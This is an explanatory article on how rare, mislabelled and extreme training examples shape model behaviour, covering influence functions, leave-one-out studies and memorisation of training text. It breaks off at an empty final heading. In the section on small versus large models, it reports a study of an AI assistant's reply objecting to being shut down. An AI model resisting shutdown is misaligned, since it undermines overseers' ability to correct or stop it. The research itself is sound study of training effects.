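# Rare and extreme training examples: their effect on model behaviour and what filtering them changes

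## What counts as rare or extreme, and what a proportional effect would be

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training data, and the datasets behind large language and image models are too big for anyone to read. Most of the data is ordinary, such as news, shop pages, forum posts and photographs of dogs. But a large dataset also contains passages that occur once and resemble nothing else in it, wrong labels, and pages that are violent, hateful or distressing. Developers have to decide whether to keep such material, and that depends on how much it changes a model. One guess is that examples count in proportion to their number, so that a millionth of the data accounts for about a millionth of the result. Another is that unusual or shocking examples have a disproportionately large effect. Testing either guess requires fixed definitions of "rare", "extreme" and "proportional".

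### How training works

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually came next. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.1 nats when the correct token had a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 nats when it had a probability of 0.001.

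Training minimises the average loss over all the examples, each with the same weight (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*). The formula has no term for how disturbing an example is, so a horrifying sentence made of predictable words adds less to the loss than a dull one containing a random serial number.

Each training step draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each parameter. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over general text or images, up to trillions of tokens for a language model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and replies, so each example is a far larger share of the data.

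### The long tail

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples is drawn from 1,000 possible kinds that follow this law. The most common kind should appear about 134 times, the tenth about 13 times and the hundredth once or twice. The 867 kinds from rank 134 onwards each have an expected count below one, but together they make up about 27% of the examples. These many rare kinds are the tail of the distribution.

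A long tail differs from a simple imbalance between two classes. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that with a 99:1 split, a model that fails completely on the minority class gets only 1% of the data wrong. With a Zipf-like distribution, failing on everything infrequent can mean failing on much of the dataset. Feldman (2019) calculates in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that singletons, the items that appear exactly once, make up about 17% of 50,000 samples from 50,000 Zipf-distributed items.

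A token that makes up a tiny share of the training data can still appear many times. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common 1% of tokens account for about 80% of occurrences. Its rarest tier consists of tokens that appear once in Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. At the same frequency, such a token would appear about 1,660 times in a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens. A token in the common tier would appear about 1.66 billion times, a million times as often.

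### Rare, atypical, mislabelled and extreme

A training example is rare if the training set contains few or no similar examples. Feldman illustrates this with the class "bird", which includes many species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A dataset's only picture of one species in flight is rare, though nothing about it is odd.

Atypical examples break the pattern of their group, but they aren't necessarily rare. *How do we get there?* (2022), a study of how neural networks learn the English past tense, counts 182 verbs with irregular forms among 4,039, or 4.5%. But the dozen most used English verbs are all irregular, so "went" and "said" are common in any large body of text. Some papers use "atypical" more narrowly. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), an atypical sample is a valid one from a thinly populated part of the distribution, while an outlier comes from outside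 the distribution.

A mislabelled example has the wrong answer attached. Li and colleagues contrast a photograph of a crab labelled "lobster" with an atypical but correctly labelled photograph of a lobster that is hard to make out against a cluttered background. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) puts mislabelled examples at over 3% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

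Extreme examples have intense content (violent, hateful, distressing or harmful), and they can be common. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 Omni to classify a million pages from each of three web datasets. It classified 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, which are both filtered. Pages that promote hate or violence made up 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample, which would come to two million in every billion pages. These figures are estimates, because the model makes mistakes. On a test set that experts had labelled by hand, it found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it classified as toxic were toxic.

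The same team distinguishes toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. For example, a page that romanticises suicide methods is toxic, while a clinical page on suicide prevention is topical. Topical pages outnumber toxic ones about three to one in C4 and FineWeb, so a rule that flags pages by subject alone would mostly flag topical ones.

Automatic measures often fail to distinguish the four kinds. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored each example by how accurately models predict it after training on other samples of the data. Mislabelled images and images from outside the distribution scored at the same end of the scale. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) had already warned that a filter for wrong labels may throw out correct exceptions. Singletons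 are even harder to classify, because one sample is not enough to tell whether its group is merely uncommon or too rare to be useful. Feldman's theory of memorisation depends on this fact.

Loss does not reliably distinguish errors from valuable exceptions either. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* cites one result in which wrongly labelled images in small classes had larger losses, and another in which neither loss nor confidence could separate them from correct ones. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) avoids the problem by constructing datasets in which 20% of the examples are known to have shuffled labels, 20% to be atypical and 60% to be typical. Nobody has this information for a real web crawl, so a threshold on loss alone will mix errors with valuable exceptions.

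### Three senses of "proportional"

The narrowest sense of a proportional effect is that the model gets better at predicting the example itself, and that this gain grows with the number of copies in the training set. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of memorisation research, call the gain self-influence and define it as performance on an example when it is in the training set minus performance when it is not. Strict proportionality can hold here only over a limited range, since a probability cannot rise above 1.

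A second sense concerns how often the behaviour in the example appears in the model's outputs, and it has an exact baseline. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) states that, at the lowest achievable cross-entropy, a model's probabilities after a given context equal the true frequencies after that context. If 95% of texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 5% with "Sydney", the ideal model gives "Sydney" a probability of 5%. Sampling from those probabilities produces the error one time in twenty, while always choosing the most likely token never produces it.

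The baseline applies to each context separately, so a behaviour's share of the whole dataset does not determine its share of the outputs. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the openings of web passages, cut at points likely to draw out toxic text. About 10% of the safe openings led to toxic results, compared with 76% of the toxic openings. The classifier judged each opening and continuation together, so the 76% figure partly reflects the openings themselves, but the outputs still clearly depend on context.

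In the widest sense, a training example's effect includes changes to outputs that have no visible connection with it. Usynin and colleagues call the effect of one training example on a model's performance on another cross-influence. If these side effects were proportional, they would start near zero and grow in line with the example's share of the data. Cross-entropy gives an expected size for frequencies within a context, but no formula does so for these side effects, so researchers can only measure them.

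A training example may greatly change a model's prediction on that example without affecting its predictions on others. For instance, a model that memorises a photograph of a crab mislabelled as a lobster will classify that photograph as a lobster, but this may not help it classify any other image. Usynin and colleagues expect models to memorise nearly all examples in the tail, but only some of those examples to noticeably improve predictions on anything else.

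### The arithmetic of a single update

A language model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's logit is p − y, where p is the token's probability and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. For the correct token, the gradient is therefore p − 1. A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the correct token's logit up with strength 1 − p.

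| Probability of the correct token | Loss (nats) | Upward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

The push on a token is one minus its probability, so a token at probability 0.001 gets about ten times the push of a token at 0.9. Suppose a common kind of example occurs a million times at 0.9, and a rare kind occurs a thousand times at 0.001. The common kind's total push is 1,000,000 × 0.1, or 100,000, and the rare kind's is 1,000 × 0.999, or 999. A proportional effect would give the rare kind a thousandth of the common kind's push. It gets about a hundredth, which is ten times its proportional share but still small.

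Greater surprise cannot increase the effect much beyond this, because the push cannot exceed 1. Lowering the predicted probability from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the loss but barely changes the push. To fully offset a thousandfold rarity, the model would already have to predict the common kind with a probability of about 0.999, leaving a push of only 0.001 per common example. Some text is that predictable, such as the end of a stock phrase, but in most running text several next words would fit.

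Whenever a token is not the correct one, training also pushes its logit down with strength p, the probability the model gives it. If a token follows a given context once in 1,000 times and the model already gives it probability 0.001, one upward push of 0.999 exactly cancels 999 downward pushes of 0.001. On average, plain gradient descent therefore settles where probability equals frequency, which is the baseline for the second sense of proportionality.

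This does not yet describe a finished model, because training may stop long before the pushes balance, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, changes how quickly the model learns rare kinds. In a simplified case from Kunstner and colleagues, the fraction of the initial error left on a class after t steps of gradient descent is (1 − απ)^t, where α is the step size and π is the class's share of the data. If α is 1, a class that makes up a tenth of the data has about 0.003% of its error left after 100 steps, while a class that makes up a ten-thousandth has 99% left.

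The same pattern appeared in a neural network trained on images of handwritten digits. The original data had ten classes of about 5,000 images each. The researchers added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner, so that half the data belonged to very small classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half. Adam, the most common optimiser in language-model training, made progress on both halves because it divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so small gradients still produce sizeable steps.

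Adam can also make a model underestimate rare tokens. When a rare token appears, it inflates the running average of squared gradients, which shrinks the step that raises the token's probability. The average then decays over the long gap before the token's next appearance, so the small steps that lower its probability grow. Kar (2026) shows in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that the probability settles below the token's true frequency as a result. In a small model of an artificial language, with an averaging window of about 20 steps, rare tokens ended with roughly a fifteenth of the probability they should have had. A window of about 1,000 steps nearly removed the shortfall. The experiment is tiny, and in pretraining, with millions of tokens per batch, the bias should affect only extremely rare tokens. Fine-tuning with small batches exposes much more of the vocabulary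 to it.

The size of an example's gradient is also a poor guide to what a model memorises. The EL2N score, which *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) uses to find wrong labels, is the length of the vector p − y, the gradient discussed above. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found that corrupting an image's label tends to raise this score, but found no apparent correlation between the scores of 1,015 images and published memorisation scores for the same images. The comparison was small and covered only one point in training. Still, there is reason to expect a weak link, because examples share parameters and later updates on other data can reinforce or undo the effect of an earlier one.

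### The questions to answer, in order

Someone with a doubtful batch of data has to answer several questions before deleting any of it, and the earlier answers affect the later ones.

1. Which kind of example is it: rare, atypical, mislabelled, extreme, or some combination? How many close relatives does it have in the dataset?
2. Which change in the model matters: better recall of the example itself, more of the behaviour it shows, or a shift in unrelated outputs?
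3. How different would the model be without it?
4. Will the model store the example word for word, and does accuracy on similar cases depend on its doing so?
5. Does training on it teach anything beyond its literal content?
6. Does the effect follow the example's share of the data, the raw number of copies, or neither?
7. What valid material would a filter remove along with it?
8. Would correcting, labelling or down-weighting the example work better than removal, and which test would expose a wrong choice?

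## Measuring what a single example changes

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training a model with and without the example and comparing the results. Everything else must stay the same, including the random starting parameters and the order of the data, because changing those also changes the model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore ask how an example shifts the whole range of models that training could produce. Some examples change that range a great deal without changing the average.

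Averaging over this randomness takes many training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that measuring an example's effect on accuracy with a standard error of σ takes about 1/σ² runs. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 100 runs per example, or about five million runs for 50,000 images. Language models have far more than 50,000 training examples, and each run takes more compute.

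### One passage, 32 models

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) directly measured the effect of a single example on a small scale. They trained 32 GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters, each on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run took 9.8 hours and 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of 1,024 tokens per batch. At step 200, they replaced one row with one containing a 194-token passage.

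The 32 models came in eight sets of four, and the models within each set were bit-for-bit identical until step 200. One model in each set, the "twin", kept the original row of training data. The second saw a true passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. The third saw an invented passage about a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and the fourth saw random keyboard characters.

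Fifty steps after the single exposure, the models that had seen the invented passage predicted it better than those that had seen the true one, by 0.039 nats. The models that had seen the true passage predicted that one better, by 0.044 nats. Both differences appeared in all eight sets and amount to about 4% more probability per token. At the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009 nats, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

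The second result is limited by the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. This was 0.025 nats for the invented passage, so the original gain of 0.039 would probably have shown up if it had lasted. For the true passage it was 0.079 nats, so the experiment could easily have missed the original gain of 0.044 even if it had not faded at all. The evidence of fading therefore rests mainly on the invented passage, and even there a smaller effect could have survived.

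The distance between two models' weights (their parameters) is a poor measure of what a model learned from an example. By the end of training, a model that had seen one of the inserted passages was 44% as far from its twin as two models with different random seeds were from each other, yet the model and its twin behaved almost identically. When Speck and Shepard blended the weights of two models in varying proportions, the loss rose by 0.15 nats between a model and its twin, compared with 4.9 nats between models with different seeds. The random characters also moved the weights as far as the prose did, to within 2%.

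The passage made up about one part in 13 million of the training tokens, so a proportional account predicts a negligible final effect. But the experiment covers only one exposure, 2% of the way through training, in a small model. The effect of a passage shown near the end would have had less time to fade. Speck and Shepard also used only one pair of prose passages, and they added the comparison of passage losses after the planned analysis.

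### Many models trained on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang made the measurement affordable for image classifiers by using each training run for many examples at once. They define two scores:

- memorisation of example i = P(correct on i, with i in the training set) − P(correct on i, with i left out)
- influence of i on test example j = P(correct on j, with i in the training set) − P(correct on j, with i left out)

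The first is the self-influence described in the previous section. To estimate both, they trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each model is then a "with" run for the examples it saw and a "without" run for the rest. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100.

Suppose that 1,400 of 2,000 models saw a photograph of a rare bird in flight and 600 did not. The results might look like this:

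| Test | 1,400 models with the photograph | 600 models without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 1,330 correct (95%) | 120 correct (20%) | Memorisation: 0.75 |
| A new photograph of the same species | 980 correct (70%) | 300 correct (50%) | Influence: 0.20 |

With this many models, the standard error of either score is at most about 0.024. The method can therefore detect strong links between two images but not the weak effects that most examples have on each other.

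The scores also differ from leave-one-out effects, because every model is missing 30% of the data. Suppose the bird photograph has one near-duplicate in the dataset. Removing only the original would change almost nothing, since the model could still learn from the duplicate. But in the random subsets the duplicate is also missing 30% of the time, so the original would score about 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.23. For someone deciding whether to delete both copies, leave-one-out retraining would be more misleading than these scores, because it would give each copy a score near zero.

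Thousands of training runs are still too many for a large language model. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained the network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This completely failed to detect memorised examples, apparently because most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every image.

### Influence functions

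An influence function estimates an example's effect from a single finished model, without retraining. The method comes from 1970s statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The idea is to give one example slightly more weight in the average loss and calculate how the best parameters would shift. If f is the output of interest, such as the loss on a test passage, then adding one more copy of example z to a dataset of N examples has this estimated effect:

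change in f ≈ −(1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the example. Training on the example pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
2. Multiply by the inverse of H, the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. This divides the push in each direction by the curvature there.
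3. Combine the resulting shift with ∇f, which gives the change in f per unit of movement in each direction.

Suppose an example pushes the parameters equally hard in two directions, but the loss curves 100 times as sharply in the first. The parameters then shift 100 times as far in the second, because moving that way raises the loss on other data much more slowly. Correcting for curvature could matter a great deal for rare examples, which may push the parameters in directions that few other examples constrain.

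The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is about 15 quadrillion entries for a model with 124 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and estimates that layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

Influence functions cannot test whether effects are proportional to the number of examples, because the formula assumes that they are. Under the formula, ten copies of an example have exactly ten times the effect of one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the error from this assumption rose sharply as they removed more examples.

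The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives this as one reason the original method performs poorly in practice. Bae and colleagues removed random training images of handwritten digits one at a time and retrained five kinds of network from scratch. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

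They traced the mismatch mainly to three causes:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution from continuing with the existing model.
- Practical versions of the formula add a constant to the curvature, called damping, to keep the inverse from blowing up. This holds the parameters close to where they started.
- If the original training stopped early, training for longer changes the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing example.

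The influence function estimates did correlate with a different quantity, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99. This quantity is the change in a trained model when it is trained a little further to undo its fit to one example, with a penalty for altering its other predictions or moving its weights far. Influence functions therefore describe a small adjustment to an existing model better than a model trained without the example.

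*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a more efficient way to compute influence, reports a somewhat better result for language models. *LoRIF* trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages, retrained it with each of 50 chosen passages left out in turn, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in all. Two influence methods had average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the true effects. Averaging over seeds removes noise that may have hidden some agreement in the earlier experiments. But each passage was about a thousandth of the training data, a far larger share than in pretraining, and a correlation of 0.4 is too weak to justify deleting a particular passage based on its score alone.

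### Gradient similarity

A method that needs less computation leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of the training and test examples directly. After a single small step of plain gradient descent on the training example, the test loss falls by about the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3), their dot product is 5, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the test loss by about 0.05. The calculation is less reliable over a whole training run because it doesn't account for how the rest of the data limits or reverses the change.

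Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared gradient similarity with two methods that correct for curvature, K-FAC and TrackStar. They removed every sentence they could find that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact, then retrained GPT-2-type models to identify what had depended on those sentences. They then checked whether each method ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential for a relevant test sentence. Gradient similarity consistently did worst, while K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts.

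Even the best methods often selected training examples that lacked the relevant pattern or fact. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples showed the right pattern, but for reflexives such as "himself" the figure was only 30%, while a simple keyword search found them every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. The researchers examined the sentences K-FAC selected for facts in Wikipedia and found that 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may have influenced the model, since a model's answer can depend on how common a name is. Others probably ranked highly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

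*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution methods perform worse when the training data contains redundant passages or distractors.

A training example's similarity to the test case does not reliably show how much it affects the model's answer. *LoRIF* compared influence methods with a search for training examples that the model represents similarly to the test case. A language model judge rated the search results as more relevant than those of LoGRA, an established influence method, by 2.83 to 2.49 out of 5. But one further training step on LoGRA's choices raised the probability of the desired answer almost four times as much as a step on the search results.

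One extreme fine-tuning example contained a request for a discriminatory monologue in a fictional setting and a reply that added a disclaimer and then complied. Both influence methods ranked it first for many test prompts on other sensitive subjects, including verbal abuse and legal negligence, but the similarity search did not find it. The authors suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying, but they did not test this by retraining without the example.

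### How unevenly influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues found that some training examples influence a given output much more than others, with influence scores that have a heavy tail roughly following a power law. But the total influence was spread over many passages, so typical outputs did not depend on only a handful of them.

*LoRIF* ranked 232,585 blocks of training text by their estimated influence on each of ten test passages, then retrained models without the top-ranked blocks. Removing the top 128 blocks, about 0.06% of the data, raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the test passage by 0.87 on average. Removing the top 25%, 454 times as many blocks, raised it by 13.1, only 15 times as much. Ten test passages are few, and models with less data also trained for fewer steps, but the effect was clearly far from proportional to the number of blocks removed.

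In image models, a single example can matter even more for one prediction. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of ImageNet photographs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended this strongly on only one training image. Removal experiments can separately measure how much such training images contribute to overall accuracy.

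Influence looks much more evenly spread across examples when it is measured on the whole model instead of one output. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the fifth of texts that were hardest to predict accounted for about 20% of this movement early and late in training, and 25% in the middle. The share of the easiest fifth fell from 20% to 15%. Harder text therefore had a larger effect, but not by orders of magnitude. The exact shares depend on how the researchers rescaled the scores, and Speck and Shepard's results suggest caution about any measure based on movement of the weights.

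### Whether small models predict influence in large ones

Developers often test a change to the data on a small model first. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the same datasets gave low losses at each size. The losses of models with 57 million parameters were good predictors of the losses of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. Differences between the small models accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation between the large ones on four of six tests, 89% on a general text collection called the Pile, and 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. When the small models used 370 times less computation, the predictions were weaker on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

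These results concern whole datasets, and the evidence for individual examples is weaker. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the influence of single ImageNet images and used the estimates to predict the losses of large image classifiers retrained on random subsets. Predictions based on a model a thousandth the size had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the actual losses, compared with 0.21 for predictions based on the large model itself. Both correlations are low, so a small model may be about as unreliable a guide as a large one.

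Grosse and colleagues found that different kinds of training passages influenced small and large language models. They examined a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. A test on a small model could therefore miss the broader effects of an emotionally charged passage.

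### Training near the edge of stability

An example's effect also depends on the training settings. Gradient descent is stable along a direction only if the curvature in that direction is below 2 divided by the step size. During training, the largest curvature often rises to about this limit and stays there, a state known as the edge of stability. The parameters then oscillate along the direction of largest curvature without diverging.

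In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied which examples benefit from training at the edge of stability. They trained small networks to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images and tracked four groups of 50: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, mislabelled images, and outliers. They made the outliers by shifting typical images far from the other class, all along the same line. When a network reached the edge of stability, they continued training one copy as before and halved the step size for another, which took it away from the edge.

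With a squared-error loss, staying at the edge sped up learning on the outliers and mislabelled images and slowed it on the other two groups. In further tests, the researchers found that a group benefited only if its combined gradient pointed along the sharpest direction and persisted. When they moved each outlier just as far but in its own random direction, the advantage largely disappeared. Unusual examples gained when they were unusual in the same way as each other, so a singleton cannot meet this condition.

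The second condition matters for language models because they are usually trained with cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the correct answer becomes more probable. When Kwag and colleagues switched to this loss, the outliers lost their advantage and only the mislabelled images still benefited. A high learning rate could therefore favour errors over valid exceptions. However, the evidence comes from small image networks trained on the entire dataset at every step, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

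### Which method to use

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Would removing this batch change the model? | Retrain with and without the whole batch, using several random seeds |
| Which predictions depend on one rare example? | Random-subset scores, if thousands of runs are affordable |
| Which training passages might explain this output? | Influence functions with a curvature correction, plus a keyword search |
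| What would one more training step on this example do? | Gradient similarity, or taking the step and measuring the result |
| Does the effect grow in proportion to the number of copies? | Retraining with different numbers of copies |

The first row is usually the most useful for a filtering decision, because a filter removes many related examples at once. A small model is a reasonable place to start if the concern is average loss. Testing for a broad change in behaviour requires a model large enough to show that behaviour, and the test should measure the behaviour itself at the end of training.

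## Which rare passages a model can repeat word for word

Research on language models finds that the passages they repeat word for word are mostly ones that occur many times in the training data. This is compatible with the view of Usynin and colleagues, who expect models to memorise nearly all the examples in the tail. They are referring to the memorisation score, which is the difference that one example makes to a model's performance on that example, whereas the research on repeated passages concerns how likely a model is to output a passage, however many copies of it were in the training data.

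Suppose a training set contains a private letter once and a standard software licence 100,000 times. With invented numbers, a 50-token passage from each might compare like this:

| | Letter | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in the training set | 1 | 100,000 |
| Typical probability of each token | 0.2 | 0.999 |
| The same after retraining with one copy fewer | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| Probability of outputting all 50 tokens | about 10⁻³⁵ | 0.95 |

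The probability of the whole passage is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so the single copy makes the letter about 10³⁰ times more likely, but in practice the model would still never output it. Given the preceding text, the model would output the licence passage 19 times out of 20, although no single copy of the licence matters. Real gains from one exposure can be far smaller than the letter's. The initial gain of 0.039 nats per token on Speck and Shepard's invented passage would multiply the probability of 50 tokens by only about seven.

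*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) uses "memorization" to describe the trained weights and "extraction" to describe reproducing memorized text in outputs. Courts have begun to face the same distinction. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data.

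### Planted secrets, duplicates and deduplication

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues planted made-up secrets in training data and checked how highly the trained model ranked them among similar strings. Later studies also tested text that was already in the data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

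Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when the training data contains more copies of it, when the model is larger and when the prompt includes more of the original. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, reports that memorisation grows log-linearly with the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much memorisation as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further copy adds less than the one before.

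These findings made deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, a standard privacy measure. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that in experiments by Lee and colleagues (2022), models trained on the original data output ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) also found that the number of copies of a passage is strongly related to how often a model regenerates it.

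### Separating memorisation from prediction

A model that continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" has not necessarily memorised any particular document. Longer passages can also be predictable, so a correct continuation is weak evidence unless similar text from outside the training data gets a much lower score. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turn this idea into a test called a matched comparison:

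1. Collect passages from the training data, and similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training data ends.
2. Calculate the model's probability for every passage in the same way.
3. Set a threshold that few of the unseen passages exceed.
4. Count a training passage as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold.

With 4,999 unseen passages and a 1% limit on false positives, for example, a training passage must score higher than the 50th-highest unseen one.

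Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict the ending of a passage it has never seen. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, correctly completed 7.54% of 10-token endings from Wikipedia articles it had trained on. It also completed 1.84% of endings from later articles, used as unseen text, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% is probably too high, because one of the later passages turned out to have been in the training data.

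Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. They paired each book with a later one by the same author and removed quotations of older texts from the later book. The highest-scoring 50-token passage left in the later book set the threshold for counting a passage as memorised. These thresholds were very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

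Much of this text would never appear in an output. To have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for passages that exceed the threshold and that the model would produce within a realistic number of attempts.

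Training on a passage may have affected the model a lot even if the passage fails the test. With a probability of 10⁻³⁵, the letter in the example above would fall below all the book thresholds, even though training on its one copy made it 10³⁰ times more likely. The book results are also weak evidence about passages that appear only once in the training data, because other web pages probably quote or copy popular books.

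### How often models copy without being asked

Most users don't give a model the opening of a training document, so testing for copying that way is artificial. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured copying under more ordinary conditions. They used three models with public training data, which were Comma, DFM Decoder (Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text) and OLMo 3 32B. For each kind of input, they generated about 10,000 outputs and searched the training data for text matching each output. The table shows how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, excluding repetitive loops. The ranges cover four combinations of model and dataset.

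| Input | Outputs with a long copied span |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest figure, and mostly copied coding exercises and code when it had no prompt. Most of the other long passages copied without a prompt were also boilerplate, such as licences, page templates and formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers.

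Some of the copied text was rare, however. In Comma's outputs without a prompt, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied span occurred exactly once in the training data in 18% of cases. The figure was 20% for DFM Decoder on its Danish data and rounded to zero for OLMo 3. When Barmina and colleagues looked up the entire span instead, it occurred once in 50%, 52% and 1% of cases, respectively. These higher shares are less informative about rare text, because a long span can be unique even if it begins with a widely copied licence.

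The search also counts only exact copies, so a template with a different name in each copy can appear to be unique. In OLMo 3's data, near-identical documents are often next to each other, which is why so few of its copied spans occur only once. The 18% and 20% are therefore better read as upper estimates of how much of the copied text was truly rare. All three models are base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and that training could make copying more or less common.

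When prompted with the opening of a training document, the models in this study reproduced that document's next 50 tokens in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long spans they copied came from other documents, so the usual extraction test, which checks only for the prompted document's continuation, missed most of the copying.

### Controlling the number of copies

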